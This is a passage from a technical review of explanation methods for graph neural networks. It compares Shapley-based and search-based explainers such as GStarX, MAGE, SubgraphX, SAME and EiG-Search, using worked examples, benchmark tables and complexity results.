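| GraphSST2 | 0.505 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| MUTAG | 0.521 | 0.525 | 0.617 |
| Twitter | 0.499 | 0.549 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.511 | 0.557 | 0.573 |

GStarX had the best score on four of the six datasets, though its margin on GraphSST2 was tiny. On BBBP it averaged 31 seconds, compared with 76 for SubgraphX and 3 for GraphSVX. In the film review, "good" had a normalized score of 0.115 with GStarX and 0.037 with GraphSVX, as expected from the argument about "not good".

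These comparisons do not show that the structure-aware value caused the improvement, because GraphSVX and SubgraphX also differ from GStarX in how they sample and how they choose explanations. Zhang and colleagues did not test GStarX with a Shapley value instead.

One of their molecules is also hard to reconcile with the case against scattered pieces. For a mutagenic molecule with nitro groups, GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms, which are not bonded to each other. Keeping just these atoms raised the predicted probability by 0.234, while keeping the complete nitro groups raised it by 0.143. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network needs only the oxygen atoms. But they consider inputs made of unconnected atoms unsuitable for computing scores. This network also averages over its nodes, so leaving out the carbon atoms may have raised the output simply because the oxygen atoms then made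 up more of the average.

### Pair scores and several motifs

The Myerson-Taylor index of Bui and colleagues is the Shapley-Taylor index of the restricted game. In Example 4, the Shapley-Taylor index of order 2 on the original game gives the pair {1, 3} a score of 1 and everything else 0, which describes v perfectly. The Myerson-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs 1/3. The nodes in a pair don't have to be neighbours, so {1, 3} still gets a score, but two thirds of the interaction moves to the pairs that include node 2.

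Bui and colleagues prove that their index is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Under one of these axioms, a node that never adds more than its own separate value when it completes a connected coalition must get just that value, with no interactions. This axiom effectively assumes the restriction. The difference between v and the restricted game is 0 for every connected coalition, so the axiom gives that difference a score of 0, however large it is for disconnected coalitions. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a network's outputs for disconnected inputs are unimportant.

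Their explainer, MAGE, uses the scores to find several motifs, which are small connected groups of nodes. It estimates the index from 200 random orderings of the nodes and stores the results in a table B, with single-node scores on the diagonal. The score of a group S is

Σ [τ B⁺(i, j) + (1 − τ) B⁻(i, j)], summed over the nodes and pairs in S.

Here B⁺ keeps only the positive scores, B⁻ keeps only the negative ones, and τ is a weight that the user sets, unrelated to the τ in GStarX. MAGE then chooses up to m connected groups that do not overlap and have at most M nodes in total, so that their scores have the largest sum of absolute values. It solves this integer optimization problem with a standard solver. The solver starts without the connectivity rules and adds them whenever its best solution breaks one.

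Suppose a chain A–B–C–D–E has a score of 0.5 for the pair {A, B}, −0.4 for {D, E} and 0 for everything else. With τ = 1/2 and a limit of two groups, MAGE would choose {A, B}, which scores 0.25, and {D, E}, which scores −0.2. Their absolute values sum to 0.45. If the whole chain counted as one group, the two effects would nearly cancel, leaving 0.05. Taking absolute values group by group lets MAGE return both a motif that supports the prediction and one that opposes it.

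The choice of τ affects how MAGE scores redundant nodes. Suppose two neighbouring nodes behave like edges c and d in Example 1, so that either one alone adds 0.3 and both together also add 0.3. Their single scores are 0.3 each and their pair score is −0.3. With τ = 1/2, the group scores 0.15, half its true effect. With τ = 1, MAGE drops the negative score and gives the group 0.6, the same score as two nodes whose effects add up. Bui and colleagues used τ = 1 in their quantitative tests because the planted or known motifs in those tests all support the prediction.

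### Replacing only the index

One of the MAGE experiments changes only the index, which none of the GStarX tests did. The researchers also switched the connectivity rules on and off. They used two synthetic datasets in which a planted motif determines the class. Each BA-2Motifs graph contains a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle, and each BA-HouseGrid graph contains a house or a 3 × 3 grid. The F1 score measures how well the selected nodes match the planted ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

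| Index at order 2 | Connected groups required? | F1, BA-2Motifs | F1, BA-HouseGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | no | 0.699 | 0.634 |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Myerson-Taylor | no | 0.854 | 0.819 |
| Myerson-Taylor | yes | 0.858 | 0.832 |

Replacing the index raised F1 from 0.709 to 0.858 on BA-2Motifs, and by even more on BA-HouseGrid. Requiring groups to be connected added at most 0.013. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from changing the index.

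It is less clear why the scores were better. Bui and colleagues repeated the BA-2Motifs test at order 3, where groups of three nodes also get scores:

| Index | Order | F1 | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0.709 | 51,000 | 11.4 |
| Myerson-Taylor | 2 | 0.86 | 7,000 | 5.1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | 0.92 | 343,000 | 104.2 |
| Myerson-Taylor | 3 | 0.96 | 25,000 | 56.8 |

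At order 3, the gap between the indices shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04, even though the Shapley-Taylor index still requires running the network on disconnected pieces. The index would probably not reach 0.92 if the outputs for those pieces were mostly meaningless. Much of its shortfall at order 2 probably comes from dividing the joint effect of five or more nodes among pairs. The restriction to connected pieces also makes many interactions exactly zero, which may reduce sampling noise. It also saves a great deal of computation.

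The test somewhat favours the restriction because every planted motif is connected. An index that moves credit toward connected groups therefore has an advantage whether or not the network works that way.

Bui and colleagues also compared scores with the actual outputs of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. They divided 50 photographs into 49 patches each and connected adjacent patches. They then used the scores of a group of patches to predict the model's output with only that group present, or the change in output after removing it, and measured the error.

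| Score | ResNet50, group kept | ResNet50, group removed | ViT-B/16, group kept | ViT-B/16, group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| Myerson | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.062 | 0.105 |
| Myerson-Taylor | 0.056 | 0.108 | 0.032 | 0.075 |

For single patches, the restriction made almost no difference. For pairs, it helped a little with ResNet50 and much more with the transformer. However, plain Shapley values predicted the effect of removing groups from the transformer's input better than either pairwise index did.

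### When the network combines separate parts

The restriction is correct in one common case, where the explainer deletes the missing nodes and the network sums the node representations and has a linear output layer. Each connected part then adds its own amount to v. Once the explainer subtracts the baseline, the Myerson value equals the Shapley value, and the restriction only reduces the number of queries.

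Many networks do not work like this. Of the six GNNs in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, four take the maximum over the nodes and two take the average. When a network takes the maximum, adding an exact copy of a part does not change the output, but the restricted game counts that part twice. Non-linear output layers can also create interactions between distant parts, as described in the section on GraphSHAP-IQ's assumptions.

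Probabilities cause an even clearer problem, because the restricted game can give totals above 1. Wang and colleagues' network gave a single N=O bond a mutagenicity probability of 0.72, so two such bonds in separate nitro groups would be worth 1.44 in the restricted game. Subtracting a baseline of 0.31 from each and adding it back once still gives 1.13.

Whether messages can pass between separate parts also depends on how the explainer removes nodes. If it masks their features but leaves the edges in place, as Muschalik and colleagues do, a masked node can still combine messages from its neighbours. Nodes 1 and 3 of a path can then interact through node 2 even when node 2 is outside the coalition.

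The values that the restricted game substitutes for the model's outputs on disconnected inputs are unreliable for the same reason as those outputs. The game replaces one input containing two fragments with two inputs containing one fragment each, and a lone fragment is no more like a whole molecule than a pair of fragments is. Concern about the original outputs is reasonable, but it doesn't justify replacing them with values that have the same weakness. Bui and colleagues say only that their index potentially reduces the problem.

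In BA-HouseAndGrid, another of their datasets, a graph belongs to the positive class only if it contains both a house and a grid, so the network has to combine separate motifs. The researchers measured how well MAGE recovered the motifs as separate groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. MAGE scored 0.998 for a graph isomorphism network (GIN) but only 0.675 for a graph convolutional network (GCN), although both networks classified more than 99% of the graphs correctly. In BA-HouseOrGrid, where either motif is enough, MAGE scored at least 0.998 for both networks.

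So the restriction need not prevent MAGE from finding two motifs that act together. But for a graph that contains both motifs, a perfect explanation would give the same two groups in either dataset, even though both motifs are required in one dataset and either is enough in the other. To tell these cases apart, a user would have to inspect the scores of pairs that span the two groups, which MAGE's objective leaves out. Those scores would also be hard to interpret, because the restriction spreads any interaction between the motifs over the nodes that connect them.

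Bui and colleagues acknowledge that computing exact scores takes exponential time. They also note that their index lets any two nodes in a connected part interact, although a GNN's layers limit how far information travels, and they leave this mismatch as an open question. The mismatch should do less harm than the restriction on separate parts, because queries on connected coalitions can reveal when two nodes in a connected part do not interact, though this takes extra computation. The restricted game, however, never runs the network on an input that would reveal an interaction between separate parts.

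A user can check for such interactions with the usual four-query formula, treating two groups of nodes that do not touch as its two players. The check is worth running twice, first with only those groups present and then by removing them from the full graph. If both results are near zero for several pairs of groups, the restriction to connected groups is probably safe for that network. If the second result is clearly not zero, the network also combines the groups in nearly complete graphs, so the interaction can't be dismissed as an effect of testing the network on scattered fragments.

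## How do search methods find the best subgraph, and what does their score reward?

A subgraph search needs a score for candidate subgraphs and a procedure for choosing which candidates to score. A poor procedure may miss the highest-scoring subgraph, but that subgraph may be the wrong one if the score is poor. A more thorough search is then more likely to return the wrong subgraph.

SubgraphX combines a tree search with a score based on the Shapley value, and Yuan and colleagues, who developed it, note that users could replace either part. For example, *PIME* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tree search on brain networks, but its score compares the model's representation of a few brain regions with a learned prototype, a typical pattern for the predicted diagnosis.

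### How SubgraphX explores a graph

SubgraphX considers only connected subgraphs, because Yuan and colleagues find disconnected nodes hard to understand as an explanation. It explores them with Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the full graph, and each branch removes one node along with its edges. If this splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. Each pass through the tree continues until the subgraph is small enough, for example five nodes. Yuan and colleagues used 20 passes and considered at most 12 nodes for removal at each step.

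At each step, the search moves to the child subgraph with the largest value of

Q + λR√N / (1 + n).

Here R is the child's own score, n is the number of earlier passes through it, and N is the total for all the children at this step. Q is the average score of the final subgraphs that those n passes reached, and λ is a constant, which Yuan and colleagues set to 5 or 10. Q steers the search towards branches that have led to high-scoring subgraphs, while the other term steers it towards children with a high R and few earlier passes.

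Suppose λ = 5 and the search has gone through child A three times, with R = 0.3 and Q = 0.4. It has never tried child B, which has R = 0.2. The rule gives A about 1.05 and B about 1.73, so the search tries B. If that pass ends in a subgraph that scores 0.1, A's value rises to 1.15 and B's falls to 1.10, so the next pass returns to A.

On the first pass, all the counts are zero, so the rule gives every child 0, whatever its score. The SubgraphX code in the Dive into Graphs library then takes the first child on its list, which by default is the one that removes the node with the fewest edges. The order of the list therefore affects the result, especially with only 20 passes.

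Yuan and colleagues tested two orders of considering nodes for removal on 50 molecules from BBBP, a dataset about which compounds cross the blood–brain barrier. Starting with nodes that have few edges took 107 seconds per molecule and scored 0.66 on the removal test, while starting with well-connected nodes took 22 seconds and scored 0.61. Removing a well-connected node is more likely to break the graph apart, which shrinks the candidate subgraphs quickly but can discard an important piece.

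### How it scores a candidate

SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player and each remaining node as a separate player. To estimate this value, it samples coalitions of the other nodes, runs the network on each with and without the candidate, and averages the difference in predicted probability. It sets the features of missing nodes to zero but leaves the edges in place, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure.

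With 100 samples, scoring one subgraph takes 200 queries. A pass that removes one atom at a time from a 25-atom molecule until 5 remain may have to score 219 subgraphs, which takes about 44,000 queries. Later passes take fewer queries when they reach subgraphs that already have scores.

*SHAP Computation* (krisrs1128) points out that a plain average over sampled coalitions estimates the Shapley value only if each coalition is sampled with probability equal to its weight in the Shapley formula. Every coalition size is then equally likely. An explainer can get these probabilities by shuffling all the players and taking those that come before the candidate. If it instead included each other player independently with probability 1/2, all coalitions would be equally likely and the average would estimate the Banzhaf value.

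The published SubgraphX algorithm samples coalitions but doesn't specify their probabilities, and the choice of probabilities can change the explanation. Suppose one candidate subgraph always adds 0.1, while another adds 1 but only when five nodes outside it are also present. The second candidate's Shapley value is 1/6, so it ranks first. If all coalitions were equally likely, its score would be its Banzhaf value, which is only 1/32, and it would rank second.

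### The L-hop cut-off

SubgraphX reduces the number of players by ignoring nodes more than L hops from the candidate subgraph, where L is the number of layers in the network. Yuan and colleagues argue that a subgraph mostly interacts with nodes within this distance, because messages travel no further.

For predictions about whole graphs, this cut-off is too short to include every interaction. Two nodes can both influence a node halfway between them, so they can interact at a distance of up to 2L. In a one-layer network, both ends of a three-node path send messages to the middle node, but the cut-off leaves each end out of the other's score. The published algorithm sets the features of excluded nodes to zero in every run, so the score omits any interaction that involves them.

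Four of the six networks in the experiments also take the maximum over the nodes, so nodes can interact at any distance. The cut-off is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy has to be tested.

Yuan and colleagues tested it on the same 50 BBBP molecules, which average about 25 atoms. The table also includes PGExplainer, which trains a model to predict which edges are important.

| Method | Time per molecule | Removal test |
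|---|---|---|
| Tree search with exact Shapley values within the cut-off | over 10 hours | none reported |
| Tree search without the cut-off, 1,000 samples per score | 865 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX, 100 samples per score | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

The similar removal scores suggest that the cut-off did little harm on these molecules. Yuan and colleagues also say it made SubgraphX 11 times faster, but the slower version used ten times as many samples. If running time is proportional to the number of samples, the cut-off itself saved only about 10%. Three hops probably reach most of a 25-atom molecule, so the cut-off excluded few nodes.

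SubgraphX scored about three times as high as GNNExplainer on the removal test, but the test favours SubgraphX. It measures what the candidate subgraph adds when all the other nodes are present, which is close to one of the contributions that the SubgraphX score averages. GNNExplainer scores edges for a different objective, and the researchers had to convert its edges into nodes before the test.

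A fairer comparison keeps the same tree search but scores each candidate by the network's output for that candidate alone. SubgraphX did better than this version in five of six experiments, so its score seems to help on the removal test. In the sixth, on a synthetic graph called BA-Shape, SubgraphX came slightly behind PGExplainer.

Yuan and colleagues call SubgraphX's computing time reasonable. Mahlau, Berg and Kayser, in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, a replication study, define "reasonable" as at most ten times as long as GNNExplainer takes. SubgraphX meets this standard in the table above, where it takes about five times as long. But in the tests in *SAME* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the ratio ranged from 3.5 on BBBP to 77 on MUTAG.

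### When does treating a subgraph as one player matter?

Möbius interactions show how the SubgraphX score differs from the sum of the nodes' Shapley values. Consider an interaction that needs a nodes inside the candidate and b nodes outside it. If all the nodes are separate players, each gets an equal share of the interaction, so the nodes inside get a/(a + b) in total. If the candidate is one player, the interaction needs b + 1 players, and the candidate gets 1/(b + 1). The difference between these shares is

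1/(b + 1) − a/(a + b) = −b(a − 1) / [(b + 1)(a + b)].

This is zero whenever a = 1 or b = 0. A pairwise interaction that involves the candidate always meets one of these conditions, because either one or both of its nodes are inside the candidate. So if a model has no interactions among three or more nodes, every candidate's score is the sum of its members' Shapley values, leaving aside the cut-off and sampling error. An explainer could compute those values once and add them up, without estimating a new score for each subgraph.

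Scoring a candidate as a single player can give a different value from summing its nodes' Shapley values. The smallest interaction that causes this has two nodes inside the candidate and one outside. In Example 3, x, y and z have an effect of 1 only together, so x and y have Shapley values of 1/3 each, which sum to 2/3. As a single player, the pair gets 1/2, because it completes the group only if z is already present.

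The difference grows with the size of the interaction. Suppose a network's output is 1 if all six atoms of a benzene ring are present and 0 otherwise. A candidate with some of the ring's atoms would get these scores:

| Ring atoms in the candidate | Shapley value as one player | Sum of the atoms' Shapley values | Banzhaf value as one player | Output for the candidate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
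| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one atom from the complete ring halves the SubgraphX score but lowers the sum by only a sixth, so the SubgraphX score strongly favors keeping the ring whole. It also ranks the incomplete rings, while the output for the candidate alone is 0 for all of them.

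The Banzhaf column shows another consequence of the sampling choice. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) notes that the Banzhaf value of a merged pair always equals the sum of its two members' values, but that this does not hold for larger groups. If SubgraphX sampled all coalitions with equal probability, its score for a two-node candidate would therefore add no information beyond the nodes' separate values.

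The search depends entirely on comparing candidates' scores, but each score comes from a different game, because each candidate merges different nodes into one player. The Shapley axioms determine only how to divide the output among the players of one game, so they provide no rule for comparing scores from different games. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless justify their score by these axioms, which they say guarantee correct and fair explanations.

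There are other ways to score a group. Zheng and colleagues count only interactions that contain the entire group, and give the group a share in proportion to its size. In Example 3, their score for x and y is 2/3. *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values* (Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto) studies measures of a coalition's overall influence. *Union Shapley Value* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) compares several extensions of the Shapley value to groups and proposes one based on the effect of removing the group.

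### Why the score favours redundant nodes

Example 2 has only pairwise interactions, so the SubgraphX score is a sum of Shapley values. Suppose p, q and r are nodes and any two of them form a connected subgraph. The pair p and q scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the pair p and r scores 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. SubgraphX would therefore choose p and q, even though they produce an output of only 0.5 by themselves, while p and r produce the full 0.7. More passes or more samples would not help, because the redundant pair has the higher score even when the scores are exact.

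The pair p and q scores higher than p and r because the score averages over the other nodes. The pair p and r adds 0.7 when q is absent but only 0.2 when q is present, for an average of 0.45. The pair p and q adds 0.5 whether or not r is present.

With a third duplicate, s, the better pair of nodes gets the higher score. Treated as one player, p and q now add 0.5 only if they come before s, so they get 0.25, while p and r get about 0.37. But the problem returns if the explanation can have three nodes, because p, q and s together get 0.5, while p, q and r get 0.45. A candidate scores higher when it includes every substitute, because no node outside it can then make its contribution redundant.

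This is reasonable if the user wants to know which nodes are necessary for the prediction, and the removal test ranks p and q higher for the same reason. But it is the wrong criterion for finding a small subgraph that reproduces the prediction.

PIME's score is closer to that second purpose, because it measures whether the kept regions alone produce a representation close to the prototype. Its explanations typically contain about 10 of 116 brain regions or 16 of 200. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues doubled the number of prototypes, nine of the top ten regions stayed the same on each of two datasets.

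Such a score depends on how the network responds to very incomplete inputs. To prepare the network for them, PIME disconnects a random 25% of the regions during training. But an explanation that keeps 10 of 116 regions removes more than 90% of them, so the resulting input may still be out of distribution.

### Growing and combining several pieces

SubgraphX returns only one connected subgraph. If two important parts are far apart, it has to include the nodes between them or leave one part out. SAME, the method of Ye and colleagues, can return several parts and builds them up instead of pruning the full graph.

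SAME first grows connected pieces from single nodes by adding one neighbour at a time. Like SubgraphX, it uses tree search to decide which additions to try, with 20 passes. It then runs another tree search, with 10 passes, over combinations of the seven highest-scoring pieces. In both stages, it scores a candidate by its Shapley value, treating the whole candidate as one player, with a similar cut-off and sampling.

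Ye and colleagues compared SAME with SubgraphX and GStarX on six datasets. The table gives the average drop in the removal test over four explanation sizes. Graph-SST2 and Graph-SST5 contain sentences. BA-Shapes involves predictions about single nodes, which GStarX does not explain.

| Dataset | SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME | SubgraphX, seconds | SAME, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.433 | 0.117 | 0.489 | 26.7 | 7.9 |
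| MUTAG | 0.379 | 0.656 | 0.702 | 151.8 | 5.7 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.262 | 0.183 | 0.373 | 36.5 | 6.1 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.283 | 0.186 | 0.393 | 71.3 | 8.8 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.493 | 0.476 | 0.549 | 85.5 | 8.2 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.181 | none | 0.214 | 162.8 | 14.1 |

SAME scored highest on every dataset and was 3 to 27 times faster than SubgraphX. Its advantage over GStarX on MUTAG is uncertain, because the standard deviations there are about 0.1. On the keep test, SAME was about as good as the best earlier methods.

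SAME uses essentially the same score as SubgraphX, so its improvement over SubgraphX probably comes from its wider choice of subgraphs and its different search. Because the scores are so similar, SAME also favors redundant nodes. It may do so more often than SubgraphX, because it can select two substitutes that are not connected.

Keeping only seven pieces could also cause SAME to miss parts that work together. Suppose an effect of 1 requires all five nodes of a house and all nine nodes of a grid. The complete house, scored as a single player, gets only 1/10 because it shares the effect equally with the nine grid nodes. The house and grid together would score 1, but SAME would never test them together if either was outside the top seven. If the grid is beyond the distance cut-off and SAME treats distant nodes as the published SubgraphX algorithm does, the house gets a score of 0 for this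 effect.

Ye and colleagues prove a bound on how far this kind of search can fall short of the best score. They assume that the score changes smoothly between nearby subgraphs, which is doubtful when synergy is strong, as in the benzene example, where removing a single atom halves the score. The bound also doesn't show whether the highest-scoring subgraph is a good explanation. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate scores no longer satisfy the Shapley axioms and that large graphs would take a lot of computation.

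### Ranking edges once and choosing the size automatically

*EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the tree search with a single ranking of edges. It uses edges rather than nodes because edges can describe more subgraphs. For example, if three atoms form a triangle, selecting all three atoms also selects all three bonds, while selecting edges can pick out just two of the bonds. An explanation made of edges also cannot contain isolated atoms.

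They also object to giving every explanation the same size. Nitrobenzene has one nitro group, while p-dinitrobenzene has two, on opposite sides of the ring. If a network responds to nitro groups, an explanation of its prediction for p-dinitrobenzene should be larger and have two separate parts.

EiG-Search first deletes each edge in turn and measures the drop in the predicted probability. Lu and colleagues divide this drop by the change in the edge weights and call the result a linear gradient. In a graph without edge weights, the divisor is the same for every edge, so the ranking is the same as in the simple deletion test from the first section.

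EiG-Search then tries the top two edges, the top three, and so on, up to all but one. For each set S, it computes the removal-test drop minus the keep-test drop. The output for the full graph cancels, which leaves

v(S) − v(all edges outside S).

The set with the highest value becomes the explanation. For a molecule with 31 bonds, the whole procedure takes about 90 queries, compared with 200 for a single SubgraphX score.

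In Example 1, deletion ranks a and b first, since removing either lowers the output by 0.6. The set {a, b} scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Adding c raises the score to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so EiG-Search returns a, b and c, which produce the full output without the redundant edge d.

EiG-Search also returns a good pair in Example 2, but partly by luck. Deletion ranks r first because p and q hide each other's effect, so the search can only try r with p or r with q. Either pair scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The redundant pair, p and q, would score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so EiG-Search would have chosen it if it had been tried.

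EiG-Search can miss a better subgraph. If ten edges that each add 0.02 replace r, deletion ranks all ten above p and q, so EiG-Search cannot include p without including all of them. The best set it finds contains 11 of the 12 edges and has a value of 0.2. The set containing only p and q has a value of 0.3, but the method never evaluates it. Lu and colleagues call the result the optimal subgraph, but it is optimal only among the sets that the initial ranking allows.

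EiG-Search took 0.14 seconds per molecule on Mutagenicity, compared with 1.44 for GNNExplainer and 420 for SubgraphX, whose times had a standard deviation of 656 seconds. Lu and colleagues measured faithfulness as the removal-test drop minus the keep-test drop, and report that EiG-Search outperformed nine other explainers on four datasets. This measure favours EiG-Search, which maximizes the same quantity when it chooses a subgraph size.

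Adding EiG-Search's search over sizes to five other explainers improved all of them. EiG-Search still did best, which suggests that its ranking also helps. These results make it a sensible choice when speed matters, but they do not show that it handles redundancy, since most of the error in the ten-edge example comes from the ranking.

### How hard is an exact search?

All these methods rely on shortcuts, and results from complexity theory suggest that some shortcut is unavoidable. These results concern a stricter goal, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the predicted class. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) call a set sufficient if fixing its features at their original values keeps the class the same, however the other features vary within a chosen distance of the original input.

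For neural networks in general, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, and such problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. A set is sufficient if every allowed change to the other features preserves the class, and even checking whether one set is sufficient is NP-hard.

The problem is much easier for an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately. Suppose a model's output is 1.0 above the threshold for the predicted class, and changing its four features can lower the output by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first three can lower it by at most 0.9 in total, so the class cannot change as long as the last feature stays fixed. In general, one can sort the features by how much each can lower the output, then let as many vary as possible without changing the class, starting with the smallest. An earlier result that Refaeli and colleagues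 cite shows that the number of checks grows only linearly with the number of features.

Refaeli and colleagues proved that interactions remove this advantage. The problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again for additive models with interactions, even if each interaction involves at most a fixed number of features. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem with a polynomial number of checks.

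Example 1 shows why sorting single features no longer works. Suppose the network predicts the class whenever the output is at least 0.7, and an edge can only be present or absent. The full output is 0.9, so it can fall by 0.2. Removing c or d alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it to 0.6, which changes the class. Sorting would wrongly suggest that both are free to vary.

Refaeli and colleagues also show when the problem becomes tractable again. They link any two features that interact, which divides the features into separate groups. If every group is small, an algorithm can compute the worst drop for each choice of free features within a group, then combine the groups with integer optimization. For groups of bounded size, the number of solver calls grows linearly with the size of the model.

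In Example 1, the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}. Freeing a, b or both can lower the output by 0.6. Freeing c or d alone does not lower it, but freeing both can lower it by 0.3. The allowed drop is only 0.2, so the algorithm can free c or d but not both, and the smallest sufficient sets are {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}.

The researchers tested this method on nine tabular datasets against two greedy methods, which start with all the features and remove one whenever a verifier confirms that the rest are still sufficient. The new method gave smaller explanations on average on all nine datasets and was fastest on seven. On HELOC, a credit dataset, its explanations contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the greedy methods. The difference was much smaller on some other datasets, such as breast cancer, where the new method's explanations contained 1.6% of the features, compared with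 1.7% and 2.4%.

These theorems do not directly cover SubgraphX, SAME or EiG-Search, which maximize a score without guaranteeing the class. The theorems are still relevant to GNNs because a GNN with a linear output layer has the same additive form, with one term for each node's receptive field. This similarity alone does not prove the problem is equally hard for GNNs, whose layers apply the same weights at every node.

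However, the tractable case is unlikely to help much with molecules. Neighbouring receptive fields overlap, so linking all the atoms that could interact usually joins the whole molecule into one group. The groups would be small only if many of the possible interactions were exactly zero.

Refaeli and colleagues offer another option that allows interactions to overlap. It uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, which lets a shared feature take different values in different interactions. This makes the worst cases independent, so the algorithm can add them up. Any set that meets this definition is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. In their main tests, which used tabular data and pairwise interactions, this version was the fastest on eight of nine datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four.

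## Does adding one edge at a time find the edges that work together?

Adding one edge at a time usually finds a cooperating pair only if one of the two edges looks useful by itself. Tree search compares whole subgraphs. Step-by-step construction instead starts with no edges, repeatedly adds whichever one helps most, and never removes any. It needs few queries and handles redundancy well, but it can miss synergy completely.

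Wang and colleagues call their version causal screening. If S is the set of edges chosen so far, the score of a further edge e is

A(e | S) = p(G) × log [p(S ∪ {e}) / p(S)].

Here p(S) is the probability of the explained class when the network receives only the edges in S, and p(G) is the probability for the full graph. Each step adds the edge with the highest score, which is the edge that gives the highest probability when added to S, since p(G) and p(S) are the same for every candidate. Apart from the factor p(G), the score is the edge's marginal contribution to S on a logarithmic scale. "Causal" refers to changing the network's input and comparing the outputs, so a high score does not show that a bond causes mutations.

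A Shapley value averages an edge's marginal contributions over all orders, but causal screening uses only one order. An edge's screening score therefore reflects its interactions with the edges added before it, but not with those added later. Wang and colleagues interpret a score near zero as a sign that the edge is redundant or irrelevant, but the edge could also be one that contributes only together with another edge that hasn't been added yet.

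Choosing four of a molecule's 31 edges one at a time takes 31 + 30 + 29 + 28 = 118 queries, while trying every set of four would take 31,465. In general, choosing K of n edges this way takes K(2n − K + 1)/2 queries. That number is manageable for molecules, but choosing 60 edges from a social network with 595 would take about 33,900.

### Why redundancy is easy

In Example 2, the first step picks p or q, which give 0.5 each, over r, which gives 0.2. Suppose it picks p. Adding q would now contribute nothing, while r would still contribute 0.2, so the second step picks r. The result is the best pair, with an output of 0.7. Shapley values and the SubgraphX score both rank p and q highest, which together give only 0.5.

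A greedy rule always takes the best next step, and it has a guarantee for functions like this one. A function is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if an edge never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. It is monotone if adding an edge never lowers the output. *When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites the classical result that, for a monotone submodular function and a fixed number of picks, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. As with the restricted game, the explainer has to subtract the baseline v(∅) first.

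For the proof, let V be the value of the best set of k edges. At any step, adding all k of those edges would close the gap between the current value and V. With diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it or more, and the greedy pick closes at least as much. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of V, which is never more than 1/e of V. Greedy choice reaches at least 75% of the best value for two edges and at least 68% for four.

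Taking logarithms preserves the order of the outputs, so the rule picks the same edges. It can still affect whether the guarantee applies, because a function may have diminishing returns in log probability but not in probability.

### Why synergy is hard

Example 1 breaks the assumption of diminishing returns, because edge a adds nothing to an empty graph but adds 0.6 once b is present. The first step picks c or d, which give 0.3 each. If it picks c, no other single edge raises the output, so the second pick is arbitrary and the output stays at 0.3, although a and b together would have given 0.6.

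If the arbitrary second pick was a or b, the third step adds the other one and the output reaches 0.9. If the second pick was d, the output is still 0.3 after the third step. An explainer that stops when no single edge raises the output would return c alone.

The submodularity ratio γ measures how far a function is from having diminishing returns. It is the largest number up to 1 for which

Σ [v(A ∪ {e}) − v(A)] ≥ γ [v(C) − v(A)]

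holds for every set A and every larger set C that contains it, where the sum runs over the edges in C but not in A. The left side adds up the separate gains and the right side contains the joint gain. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Das and Kempe proved that greedy choice achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value for a monotone function. In the proof above, the best next edge then closes at least γ/k of the gap instead of 1/k.

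In Example 1, a and b add 0 separately and 0.6 together, so γ is 0 and greedy choice is guaranteed only 0% of the best value. It still reaches half of the best value, but only because c and d are worth 0.3. If they were worth 0.01, it would reach 0.01 out of 0.6. If c and d stay at 0.3 but a and b each add 0.1 alone and still add 0.6 together, γ rises to 1/3, which guarantees 28% of the best value. Greedy choice then picks c, followed by a or b, and reaches 0.4 out of 0.6.

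Message passing alone can cause this failure. Suppose a target node has two neighbours. The edge to the first adds 0.05, and a second-hop edge through that neighbour adds another 0.5, but only once the first edge is included. The edge to the second neighbour adds 0.1. A greedy method that can pick two edges chooses the ones to the two neighbours, for a total of 0.15, although the two edges on the route through the first neighbour would give 0.55.

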